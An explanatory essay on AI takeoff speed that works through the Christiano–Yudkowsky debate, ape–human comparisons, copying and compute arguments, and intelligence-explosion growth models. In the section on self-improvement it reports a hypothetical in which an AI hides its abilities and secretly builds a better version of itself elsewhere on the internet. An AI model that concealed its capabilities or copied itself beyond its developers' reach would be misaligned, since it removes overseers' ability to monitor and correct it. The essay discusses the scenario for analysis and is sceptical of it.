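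Neuron counts explain some of this. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method of dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. She found about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, roughly three times her estimate for a chimpanzee and close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Carl Shulman brought her results into the discussion among Christiano and colleagues. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but 98% of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, perhaps because it has to control a complex trunk. The human cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception and thought, has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's, although the elephant's is twice as heavy.

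Primates also pack neurons more efficiently as their brains grow. Brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power of about 1.1 in primates and 1.6 in rodents. A primate with ten times as many neurons therefore needs a brain about 13 times as heavy, while a rodent needs one about 40 times as heavy. This looks like an improvement in biological hardware, and all primates share it. Birds also have unusually many neurons for the size of their brains.

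These findings bear on the claim that a small change in design caused the leap, because they suggest that much of the change between chimpanzees and humans was the addition of neurons, building on an innovation that came much earlier. But neuron counts cannot show that the circuits stayed the same, and researchers disagree about how much the human brain was reorganized as it grew. For example, Yudkowsky mentioned that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had expanded twice as fast as the rest. Herculano-Houzel's group found that it contains about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, but some other researchers, using brain scans, find that it takes up an unusually large share of the human cortex.

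The elephants remain something of a puzzle. Shulman suggested that they gain less from intelligence because they have no hands. Among people, intelligence is more closely related to success in science or medicine than in simple manual work, and he guessed that the benefit to an elephant might be 4 to 10 times smaller than to a human. But elephants weigh about 40 times as much as people. By the usual scaling laws, an elephant uses about 12 to 16 times as much energy, so a human brain would use a correspondingly smaller share of it. On these very rough figures, that reduction still outweighs the smaller benefit. Shulman said he didn't find the available explanations fully satisfying.

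Before Shulman joined the discussion, Cotra observed that Yudkowsky had given reasons to expect an algorithmic innovation between dinosaurs and humans, but none to expect a major one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the second. He expected the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to have had 95% of what distinguished hominids from dinosaurs. He still thought, though less strongly, that many smaller circuit changes must have accompanied the brain's later growth.

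This weakens the example as evidence that AI needs one more great insight. Cotra later asked why, if the crucial innovation came long before humans, its counterpart in AI shouldn't also be in the past. It could have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. Later progress would then come mostly from scaling up. Growth through scaling can still be fast, but developers can see it coming and decide how quickly to pay for it.

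Variation among people offers another way to estimate how brain size affects cognitive ability. According to Shulman, brain volume and measured cognitive ability have a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, so volume accounts for only 9–16% of the variation. But Christiano had extrapolated from human variation to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, and estimated that its ability would be about four standard deviations below average, or an IQ of 40.

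A rough calculation gives such a figure. The standard deviation of human brain volume is around 10%, and 1.1 multiplied by itself eleven or twelve times is about 3, so a threefold difference in volume is eleven or twelve standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.35 between volume and ability, that predicts a difference of about four standard deviations in ability. After this estimate, Christiano took the hypothesis that size explains most of the gap more seriously, because he had expected chimpanzees to fall far below the extrapolated line. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small healthy ones. The calculation also extends a weak correlation far beyond the range of healthy human brains, so it shows at most that the size hypothesis isn't absurd.

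Another version of the argument compares humans with each other. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann was far better at technical work than an average person, with a brain of about the same size. Christiano conceded that his reply is weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did chimpanzees. He compared the gap to differences in running speed, where being four standard deviations above average means going about 50% faster. The land speed record had taken only about eight years to rise by that much each time. If computing improves ten times as fast as cars did, AI might go from an ordinary person to von Neumann in less than a year. Christiano admitted that this seemed to undermine his point, and said he no longer thought it was a very good analogy.

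### Children, apes and culture

The second step of the argument compares the power of the two species, but individual intelligence may explain only part of that difference. No single person knows how to build a nuclear plant from raw materials. AI Impacts said it would take the evolutionary arguments more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes on measures that evolution had plausibly been selecting for, and if this explained human success better than a new ability to share innovations did. It also wanted to know how brain size relates quantitatively to intelligence.

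In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The tests included physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing the right tool, and social tasks, such as following a pointing gesture or copying someone's solution to a problem.

| Group | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
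|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at physical tasks, but they were about twice as good at social ones. Critics have objected that human experimenters ran the tests, which probably helped the children, especially on the social tasks. The result also depends on age. In a later study of 48 children and 42 chimpanzees and bonobos, all between two and four years old, the two-year-old children again did about as well as the apes on physical tasks, but by age four the children were ahead on those too.

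These results are evidence against a large gap in every kind of thinking from the start. They fit the view that humans have a special talent for learning from others, which then improves their other abilities. But a four-year-old's lead could also come from a brain that develops for longer, so the tests don't separate the effects of culture from those of brain design.

Lewis Dean and colleagues looked more directly at whether apes can build on one another's discoveries. In 2012, they gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage built on the solution to the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees and none of the capuchins had reached the last stage. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the last stage. They explained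 the solution to one another, copied what worked and shared their rewards, which the animals hardly ever did.

Chimpanzees can sometimes learn from others a skill they fail to invent, although this is still far from the steady accumulation of skills seen in humans. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that none of 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary had worked out how to operate a food dispenser in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to operate it.

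The history of technology also favours a large role for culture. Human brains have not grown in the last 100,000 years, while farming, writing, industry and computers have all appeared in the last 12,000. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected stories of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had seen it eaten but didn't copy the whole method, and both died. Their brains were as large as those of the Yandruwandha, but they lacked the knowledge that generations of local people had built up.

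Culture may still have had a sharp threshold. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo describes research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first mistake comes, on average, on attempt 1/(1 − *p*). That is the 10th attempt at 90% accuracy, the 20th at 95% and the 100th at 99%. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore greatly increase how long a discovery survives and how much others can add to it.

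Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture:

- It isn't very useful to them until their other abilities are close to human level (40%).
- It would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly (45%).
- It is too complex for them to acquire (15%).

The percentages are his rough estimates of how likely each explanation is to be the most important. Only the explanation about selection supports Christiano's reply. It has some difficulty explaining why many animals did evolve to make sacrifices for relatives, since proto-language could have started within families in the same way. If instead culture is useless or unreachable below some level of ability, developers who aim for its AI counterpart from the start may gain nothing from it for a long time and then a great deal at once.

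It is less clear whether AI has such a counterpart. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that it does not. A "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a sudden broadening of an AI's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with. In Pope's account, early human brains improved smoothly. Animals had always learned far faster during their lives than evolution could change their genes, but almost everything they learned died with them. Culture let humans pass on much more of what they learned, which made use of a huge capacity for learning that they already had. He thinks AI developers have no comparable untapped capacity, because they already train their systems on much of what people have written down.

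Pope's account explains the speed of human progress without a sudden change in brain design, which makes the leap much weaker evidence for an abrupt AI takeoff. AI could still have bottlenecks of its own. In November 2021, Yudkowsky described a hypothetical takeoff that begins with a new training method, which looks like an improvement of only about 20% but lets an AI keep learning from its own experience as it works. A system that did this well and shared the results with all its copies might gain something like what culture gave humans. But developers know this would be valuable, and unlike evolution, they can work on it deliberately.

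### How late a general mind becomes useful

Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) returned to evolution on 4 November, after searching at length, mostly without success, for predictions about AI on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky hoped that disagreeing about the past would be more productive. He asked Christiano to agree that, at least on the surface, human evolution fit the abrupt view better, because one species had won everything with no real competition. Christiano agreed that humans had won more than he expected any AI project to win. He added that humans did have competitors, but these were tens of millions of years behind, and that natural selection has nothing like companies that raise money and form coalitions.

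Yudkowsky then compared general intelligence to a substance, G, that a brain produces and that is worth little until there is a large pile of it. Until very recently, humans were slower than cheetahs. Someone investing in speed 10,000 years ago would have put their money into better muscles and tendons and would have had no reason to copy humans. By the time humans built cars, they had already taken over the world. AI might likewise earn less than specialized machines until shortly before it becomes overwhelming, in which case the investment that Christiano was counting on would go into those machines.

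Christiano accepted the story about cheetahs but said it was about the wrong task. Outrunning a cheetah corresponds to an AI that works as a better robot, while he cared about when AI starts to replace the people who design robots, and especially the people who design AI. Evolution has no counterpart to this, because no early human helped natural selection improve its methods. He argued that even an AI that was mediocre at research would be spectacularly valuable, and that AI would reach this point years before any takeover. To Yudkowsky, an AI that could replace robot designers sounded like a sign that the world was about to end or already had.

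The analogy seems weakest on the value of partial intelligence, which is much more useful in an AI than it was in a hominid. A partly intelligent hominid had to survive on its own in the wild, whereas people can give an unreliable AI the parts of a job that it does well and check the results. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* makes the same observation in a note.

Christiano also disputed that general intelligence had become useful so late. He thought human brains were far better than other animals' at dexterity, navigation and planning movements, even without tools. He expected that a human brain in an elephant's body, given time to adapt, would beat an ordinary elephant in a fight. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was a crux of their disagreement. Christiano said he could change his mind if reasonable experts on animals told him that humans aren't that good at controlling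 their bodies, though this alone would not persuade him of an abrupt takeoff.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how foreseeable the rise of humans was. Christiano thought an observer could have seen brains growing unusually fast millions of years ago and culture taking off hundreds of thousands of years ago, and could have seen by 20,000 years ago that something enormous was coming. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would have seen this without hindsight, and suspected that sensible people at the time would have dismissed a forecast of Moon landings. Both can be right, because the growth was gradual enough to measure but no other species could have understood the measurements or acted on them.

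### Which picture language models resemble

The analogy is fairly strong evidence that minds can have general abilities extending far beyond anything that shaped them, since evolution produced one such mind without foresight, starting from an ordinary ape. This counts against the view that AI will always need separate work for each skill. The analogy is much weaker evidence about timing, because humans are a single case, the change took millions of years, and the most dramatic part of it came from accumulated knowledge, which AI systems receive in training. The inference also depends on whether time is measured on an evolutionary scale, where ten thousand years is very short, or in human generations, of which that period contains hundreds.

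In 2021, Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He considered it less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee, but able to handle a much wider range of written problems because it had memorized shallow patterns from a huge amount of text. He thought this might be a different route to some abilities, and that a deeper kind of generality had yet to be discovered.

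The language models of 2026 are hard to place on the line from ape to human. They can do mathematics far beyond most people, yet they make mistakes on practical tasks that a careful child would avoid. No animal has had this mix of abilities. It is closer to what Christiano expected when he said that the AI version of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a chimpanzee. Developers selected for usefulness, and the models became useful in writing, programming and research while they still had large gaps in their abilities. They attracted investment before they had all the components of general intelligence.

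Yudkowsky had said that if models like GPT-3 stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture to get much further, he would think it more likely that humans differ from apes in kind and not only in degree, which would favour his side. Developers have since made large gains by means other than size, notably reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for working through a problem to a correct answer. This mostly changed how they train models, not the architecture, so it doesn't clearly meet his condition, though scaling alone doesn't explain the gains either.

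Yudkowsky can still argue that the deeper kind of generality is still to come, and that today's models have an unusually productive version of the shallow kind. Their uneven abilities are compatible with that. But original work in mathematics is hard to call shallow, and the more of it models do, the less there is for the missing ingredient to explain. His argument from evolution shows that a leap like the human one is possible, but predicting one in AI now requires evidence about what these models lack and how quickly developers could supply it.

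## Missing insights, generality thresholds and rapid copying

Human evolution is one of the reasons people have given for expecting a jump. Grace listed eleven on the AI Impacts website on 23 February 2018, the day before Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that the debate had changed disappointingly few minds and that much of the evidence seemed to exist only in personal conversations.

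Grace's page starts from the low base rate of large jumps in technology, then goes through eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception. For each, she gives the argument, the objections, and usually what she would have to learn to find it compelling. None had convinced her so far, but many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her, so she suspected she was missing something.

Christiano replied to many of the same arguments in his essay, and Yudkowsky answered those replies in 2021. Some of the arguments work only if another jump has already happened.

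### Copying a finished system

Developing the first AGI may take years, but copying it takes very little extra effort. A million copies could soon exist, which would look like a jump in the world's total intelligence.

Grace replied that almost every product, especially software, costs much more to develop than to reproduce, and that this rarely causes a jump. A new audio player can spread to computers everywhere, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player. People already have something that works, so they also switch gradually.

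Suppose a field employs a million human engineers, and AI companies have enough machines to run a million copies of a new model. Each copy does as much work as one engineer. After the release, the field does the work of two million engineers, but the size of the increase depends on what the machines were running before.

| Output of each copy of the old model, compared with an engineer | Total work before | Total work after | Increase |
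|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 million | 2 million | 5% |
| 50% | 1.5 million | 2 million | 33% |
| 10% | 1.1 million | 2 million | 82% |
| No old model | 1 million | 2 million | 100% |

When a company makes a million copies of a new model, they add little if the old model was nearly as good, but if there was no old model, they double the field's workforce almost overnight. Grace concluded that copying can amplify a jump but can hardly cause one. She granted that human-level AGI built in 2018 would have spread very quickly, because computers were doing nothing nearly as valuable, but building it then would already have been a jump.

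Christiano gave a similar reply about deployment time. AI in 2018 was slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be quick to deploy, but he expected systems in between to take an intermediate time.

The table assumes that ten copies working at 10% are as good as one engineer. If the job needs something the old model can't do at all, even a million copies may be useless, however similar the old and new designs are. The case with no old model then applies. Yudkowsky thought this could easily be true of AI. The argument from copying therefore depends on whether slightly worse AI is only slightly less useful.

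### Training that costs more than running

Developers use computing power to search for a good design, train a system with it, and run the trained system. Searching seems to take much more computing power than training, and training much more than running. Whoever finds a design for AGI may therefore already have enough hardware to train it quickly and run vast numbers of copies.

A rough calculation for language models shows how many copies the training machines could run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token of text (a word or part of a word). Running the model takes about two. Machines that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day. If a day's work takes a million tokens, they could do the work of 450,000 people. This estimate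 is optimistic, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text. Models that reason at length before answering also need more tokens per task, and if they need ten times as many, the same machines could do the work of only 45,000 people.

Grace saw this as a variant of the argument from copying, with the same weakness, which is that the copies mostly replace somewhat worse software, however many the developers run. She thought it more plausible here that she had failed to understand a stronger version of the argument. Christiano again replied that somebody else would train a slightly worse AI first.

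Yudkowsky answered that before evolution can produce a human, it can produce *Homo erectus*, "which is a slightly worse human". He also objected that Christiano was taking alignment for granted, since the owners of a slightly worse AI can earn money or win wars with it only if they can get it to do what they want. This is a good objection, because developers who can't safely use their best systems may keep running much weaker ones. The eventual switch to a system they trust, or to one that escapes their control, could then be a large step in capability.

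### A technology that starts high

Some measures go from zero to a large number as soon as a new technology exists. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, though it didn't fly far, fast or high. Nobody had to build albatross-sized aeroplanes first. AGI might likewise start high on a measure that matters, because it would be an especially new kind of thing. If fully developed AGI is enormously powerful, the first working version might be very powerful too.

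Grace thought it was no coincidence that the examples she could find were unimportant. When something matters, people have usually been pursuing it in other ways, so there is a broader measure with a longer history. For example, an AGI with a revolutionary ability should also cause a jump in how much profit its owner can make from given resources. "Starting high" would then describe the jump without explaining it. Grace said she would find the argument more compelling if somebody found a counterexample or history showed that technologies that eventually became valuable tended to start high.

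In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about a possible case of abrupt progress: Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, which had come out the month before. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, since he doubted that earlier coding assistants could have written a simple asteroid game. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration but said it still wasn't useful. He cared about whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be a really big deal, and he thought they had built Codex somewhat before that point.

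Christiano suggested that Codex might quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double every year. After four doublings, that would be less than $160 million. In November 2025, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code alone was earning $1 billion a year at its current rate. Coding assistants started low and improved with each new model, as Christiano expected, but revenue grew much faster than he had guessed.

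### A single missing insight

If copying, low running costs and a high starting point mostly need another jump to produce an abrupt takeoff, something else has to cause that jump. One candidate is a single missing insight, which Christiano called "secret sauce" and Grace called "one algorithm". *Secret sauce for intelligence* describes this idea as a cluster of related disagreements. One is whether AGI needs a few large discoveries or many small, messy ones. Another is whether intelligence is simple, perhaps in the sense that a short program could produce it. People can disagree about one and not the other, because finding a short program might take many small discoveries.

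Grace gave three reasons to think intelligence might be simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly. Many other intellectual tasks might require little beyond the kinds of thinking needed to play Go. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might already be the right algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

She replied that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. To find the argument compelling, she would need a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even for an invention. She would also need evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps, and that earlier searches had missed them.

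Christiano made much the same point. He added that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights, and asked for the best historical counterexamples. Yudkowsky offered several, including fission weapons, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 had astonished researchers in its field even though the first AlphaFold had already surprised them. Yudkowsky granted that its many components probably had precedents across AI research, but thought that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. AlphaFold 2 is therefore a good example of one group pulling ahead, but because it combined so many components, it is a poor example of a single insight.

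A reader of Christiano's essay suggested a more precise version of the argument. Some insights change how quickly the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A simple method for sorting *n* items takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, or a trillion for a million items. A better one takes about *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps, or 20 million, which is 50,000 times fewer. If AI researchers are using the wrong kind of method for some crucial problem, finding the right one could cause a jump in AI capabilities.

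Christiano said that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common, but he knew of none with a significant economic impact. The reader had only a niche example from unpublished research, and agreed that such gains are rare on problems many people care about, because no giant improvements are left once somebody has found a nearly optimal method. Many people care about AI, but nobody knows how close its methods are to optimal.

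### A threshold of generality

The other main candidate is a threshold of generality, past which a system can learn anything. According to one later defence of this idea, an AI below the threshold needs outside signals, such as the results of trial and error, to adapt to a new field, while an AI above it can invent new concepts and build further ones on them, so its learning sustains itself.

Christiano's argument about trade-offs implied that developers would get generality early, in slow or expensive systems. He suspected that people in 2018 could already have built systems that would learn without limit given enough time, but that such systems would have been too slow to be worth building. He thought people were instead picturing early AI as a human with a handicap that gradually shrinks to zero.

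Grace used an imaginary gun to make a related argument about thresholds. In her example, guns are a hundred times as useful if their bullets travel just over 500 metres per second, and existing guns fire them at 100. A manufacturer should be willing to build the faster gun even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much. The first one would cause a jump in speed but would hardly improve value for money. Grace noted that the argument was theoretical and that she didn't know how well the evidence supported it.

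She also considered a threshold set by human ability. In a world that humans dominate, a machine that goes from slightly worse than them to slightly better might make an enormous difference. She replied that people vary a lot in skill, and a machine's advantage varies from task to task, so there is no single point at which it overtakes them. She would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some important respect.

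Yudkowsky argued that people would not necessarily have years to adjust even if the first general AI was weaker than a human. An exciting result could lead its developers to use 100 times as much computing power. The system might also begin with abilities that human ancestors lacked when they started thinking deeply, such as writing code as well as Codex, doing exact arithmetic and accessing its own code.

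Grace had discussed a similar point under "uneven skills". By the time a self-driving car is good enough at everything to replace a driver, it may be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. She replied that people can often use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already use computers to navigate. But she admitted that this doesn't work for every strength, because a human driver can't use a computer's speed.

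Yudkowsky is right that early generality doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, but he was less clear about where the threshold lies. He told Christiano that the world-ending system might be the first that "scaled with compute", the first to reach "the real core of generality", or the first whose improvements led to further improvements in a chain reaction. These three thresholds could be years apart. GPT-3 had already shown in 2020 that language models improve with more computing power, and it didn't set off a chain reaction.

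### Understanding that arrives all at once

Christiano also considered whether understanding might "click", so that an AI goes from understanding very little to understanding almost everything. One reason to expect this is that all knowledge is connected. He said he didn't yet understand the argument and wasn't sure it had any merit. Grace's list has no equivalent argument.

Yudkowsky said this wasn't the idea. He was thinking of how human brains had generalized, so this is another version of the argument about generality. But he did think that a lot of things had seemed to start working at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

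How sudden such a change looks depends partly on what people measure. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task 12% of the time, at 95% it reaches 36%, and at 99% it reaches 82%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden ability to do the task. *takes on takeoff* likewise notes that smooth growth in computing power or investment can produce jumps in measures that depend on them.

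One reply to *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* applies this kind of criticism to "grokking", in which a neural network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The change looks sudden in a well-known graph because each mark on the horizontal axis stands for ten times as much training as the last. The improvement begins about 3% of the way through training, and the remaining 97% takes up only about one and a half intervals between marks.

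This weakens the evidence that understanding arrives suddenly, but its effects may still be sudden. A customer who pays only for finished work gets little value from a model that completes 1% of its tasks and a great deal from one that completes 82%. But anyone who tracks the model's success on individual steps can anticipate that improvement.

### Whether language models needed one insight or more scale

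Yudkowsky's examples of key insights also included the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, a little over two points better than the previous best system. Transformers showed much broader abilities after people made them far larger. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3, which had nearly the same design, had 175 billion a year later.

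*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fourfold a year. Better algorithms have contributed more than half as much progress as the growth in computing power. These averages don't show whether the algorithmic gains came from one insight or hundreds.

In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual AI innovations from 2012 to 2023 and found that most made little difference. They attributed most of the efficiency gains they could explain to the switch from an older design to the transformer, whose advantage grew as models used more computing power.

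This partly supports both sides. One insight seems to have mattered much more than the others, as Yudkowsky would expect, but most of its benefit arrived over several years because people still had to build the machines that made it valuable. If somebody finds the next such insight when companies already have enormous data centres, most of the benefit could arrive almost at once.

### How much reasoning training added

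Reasoning training is the best test so far of what a late insight can do, because developers applied it to models that were already large. It is a form of reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a computer can check. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the training had raised one model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later said the computing for this training cost about $200,000, less than 4% of what it had reported spending to train the underlying model.

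A small addition had made an enormous difference on this test, much as Yudkowsky's view suggests. But the score rose gradually over thousands of training steps. OpenAI had released o1, a model with similar abilities, four months earlier, so OpenAI's lead was short.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training improved results on some mathematics and science tests roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add at least another factor of two, the combined growth is at least eightfold a year, and a tenfold gain equals at most about 13 months of progress. This figure is rough and applies to the kinds of task that benefited most, but it is far below the ten years that Grace used as her threshold for a large discontinuity.

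Reasoning training also led some commentators to say that AI had crossed the threshold of generality. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, called o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, AGI. *AGI is not a milestone* takes such claims as a sign that the label means little. It argues that no clear capability threshold has special significance, and that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world. The release of o3 didn't transform the world overnight. This is evidence against a threshold that a system crosses just by becoming good at a wide range of tasks, but not against one that depends on learning without help.

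A comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggests that a fast takeoff could begin when somebody gets language models to keep learning on their own without the learning going wrong. The commenter compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that improved by playing games against itself, and to a mathematician who learns by doing mathematics. Reasoning training achieves part of this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to apply where nobody can reliably tell good answers from bad ones, so a method that worked there could still produce a larger jump than reasoning training did.

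## Whether self-improving AI would produce a sudden jump

Recursive self-improvement could cause an abrupt takeoff even if the other arguments for one fail, because AI that could do AI research might find whatever insights were missing. Christiano also expected AI to speed up its own development, but over years. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

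In their exchange, Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, but he thought Christiano was treating "before" as five years before, when it could mean five days. People took 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. Yudkowsky thought the matching interval for AI might be a month, or possibly an hour, and that it made little difference which.

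This conversion assumes that AI will outpace its developers about as much as human culture outpaced natural selection. Natural selection could hardly respond in 10,000 years, whereas AI companies release several models a year and can change their plans between them. So the comparison shows that the interval could be very short but gives little reason to expect a month in particular.

### The chain reaction

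Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Yudkowsky pointed out that the reaction behaves very differently at *k* = 0.999 than at *k* = 1.001.

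At a factor of 0.999, one starting neutron leads to 1 + 0.999 + 0.999<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 neutrons in all, and then the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the number grows without limit for as long as the factor stays there. The table gives the average number of neutrons in a single generation.

| Generation | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |
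| 20,000 | 0.000000002 | 480 million |

A tiny difference in the factor can therefore determine whether much happens. But the comparison holds the factor fixed in each case, so it leaves out how long the factor takes to rise from 0.999 to 1.001. It also leaves out how long a generation lasts.

In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a nuclear reactor in layers and measured the neutrons as it grew. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation, and the reaction sustains itself once the factor reaches 1. Each starting neutron leads to 10 in all when the factor is 0.9, to 100 at 0.99 and to 1,000 at 0.999, so the team could work out in advance which layer would take the reactor past the threshold. After that, the reaction doubled only about every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds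 late. In a bomb, the factor is much higher and a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second.

Suppose each improvement to AI leads it to find *k* more on average, while human researchers keep adding improvements of their own. For *k* below 1, total progress is then 1/(1 − *k*) times what the researchers would achieve alone. Progress is twice as fast when *k* is 0.5 and ten times as fast when *k* is 0.9, but the process can't sustain itself until *k* reaches 1. If *k* rises by 0.1 a year, people will see five years of increasingly fast progress as it goes from 0.5 to 1. If a single new model raises *k* from 0.1 to 1.1, they will see only an 11% speed-up beforehand.

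Yudkowsky sketched how something like the second case could happen. A company uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then has the next version work on improving itself. The result is substantially better at the job, so the developers give it ten times as much computing power. It becomes deeply general, realizes that it should hide its abilities, and secretly builds a better version of itself elsewhere on the internet. This scenario requires the factor to rise sharply within one or two steps, and the arithmetic of chain reactions gives no reason to expect that.

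### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky had treated the question more carefully in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its central idea is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He discussed evidence from human evolution, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believed related investment in a mind to the resulting ability, and say which curves history had ruled out.

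Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computer chips. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But if each doubling needed twice as much thought as the last, every doubling would take two years.

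Chips have become harder to improve. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the usual pace of improvement took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because chips also improved enormously over that period. An explosion depends on whether an AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

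### When research pays for itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Tom Davidson co-wrote, presents a simple growth model of self-improving AI. It assumes that AI can already do all AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Progress then comes only from better software, which lets the same hardware run more AI systems doing research.

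Both cases below start with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, and each later doubling takes more papers than the one before.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
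| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the fizzle scenario, progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each step while the number of researchers only doubles. In the explosion scenario, the number of papers needed rises by only half with each step, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits first, but nobody knows how far away they are.

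Economists summarize whether software progress speeds up or slows down with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before, so doublings come faster and faster if *r* is above 1 and more and more slowly if it is below 1. *r* settles at about 0.6 in the fizzle scenario and about 1.7 in the explosion scenario.

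Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and software quality in the model becomes infinite in under three months. If *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in this case, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months.

Progress looks almost the same for a long time whether *r* is just below or just above the threshold of 1. With an *r* of 0.99, the tenth doubling of software efficiency takes about 6% longer than the first, and with 1.01 it takes about 6% less time. By then the software is about a thousand times as efficient. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't cause a jump by itself. A very short takeoff needs either an *r* well above 1 or a fast start, which could come from a company replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones.

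### Estimates of the returns

Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to put numbers on how abrupt self-improvement would be. It predicted clearly superhuman AI within a year of AI that can do all jobs. Astral Codex Ten reproduces one of the calculations behind this figure. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 years of human work. Davidson supposed that it would take 100 times as much once somebody built AGI, or 4 million years of work. But a company that had just trained an AGI could use a tenth of its computers to run 100 million copies, so he expected the first doubling to take about a month.

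Davidson's full model had 16 main parameters and about 50 others, many of them guesses. Most changes to them moved the dates without removing the explosion. A heavy penalty for having many researchers work in parallel could remove it, as could strong bottlenecks from work that AI can't do. Davidson also guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which already looked much too late a few months after he released the model.

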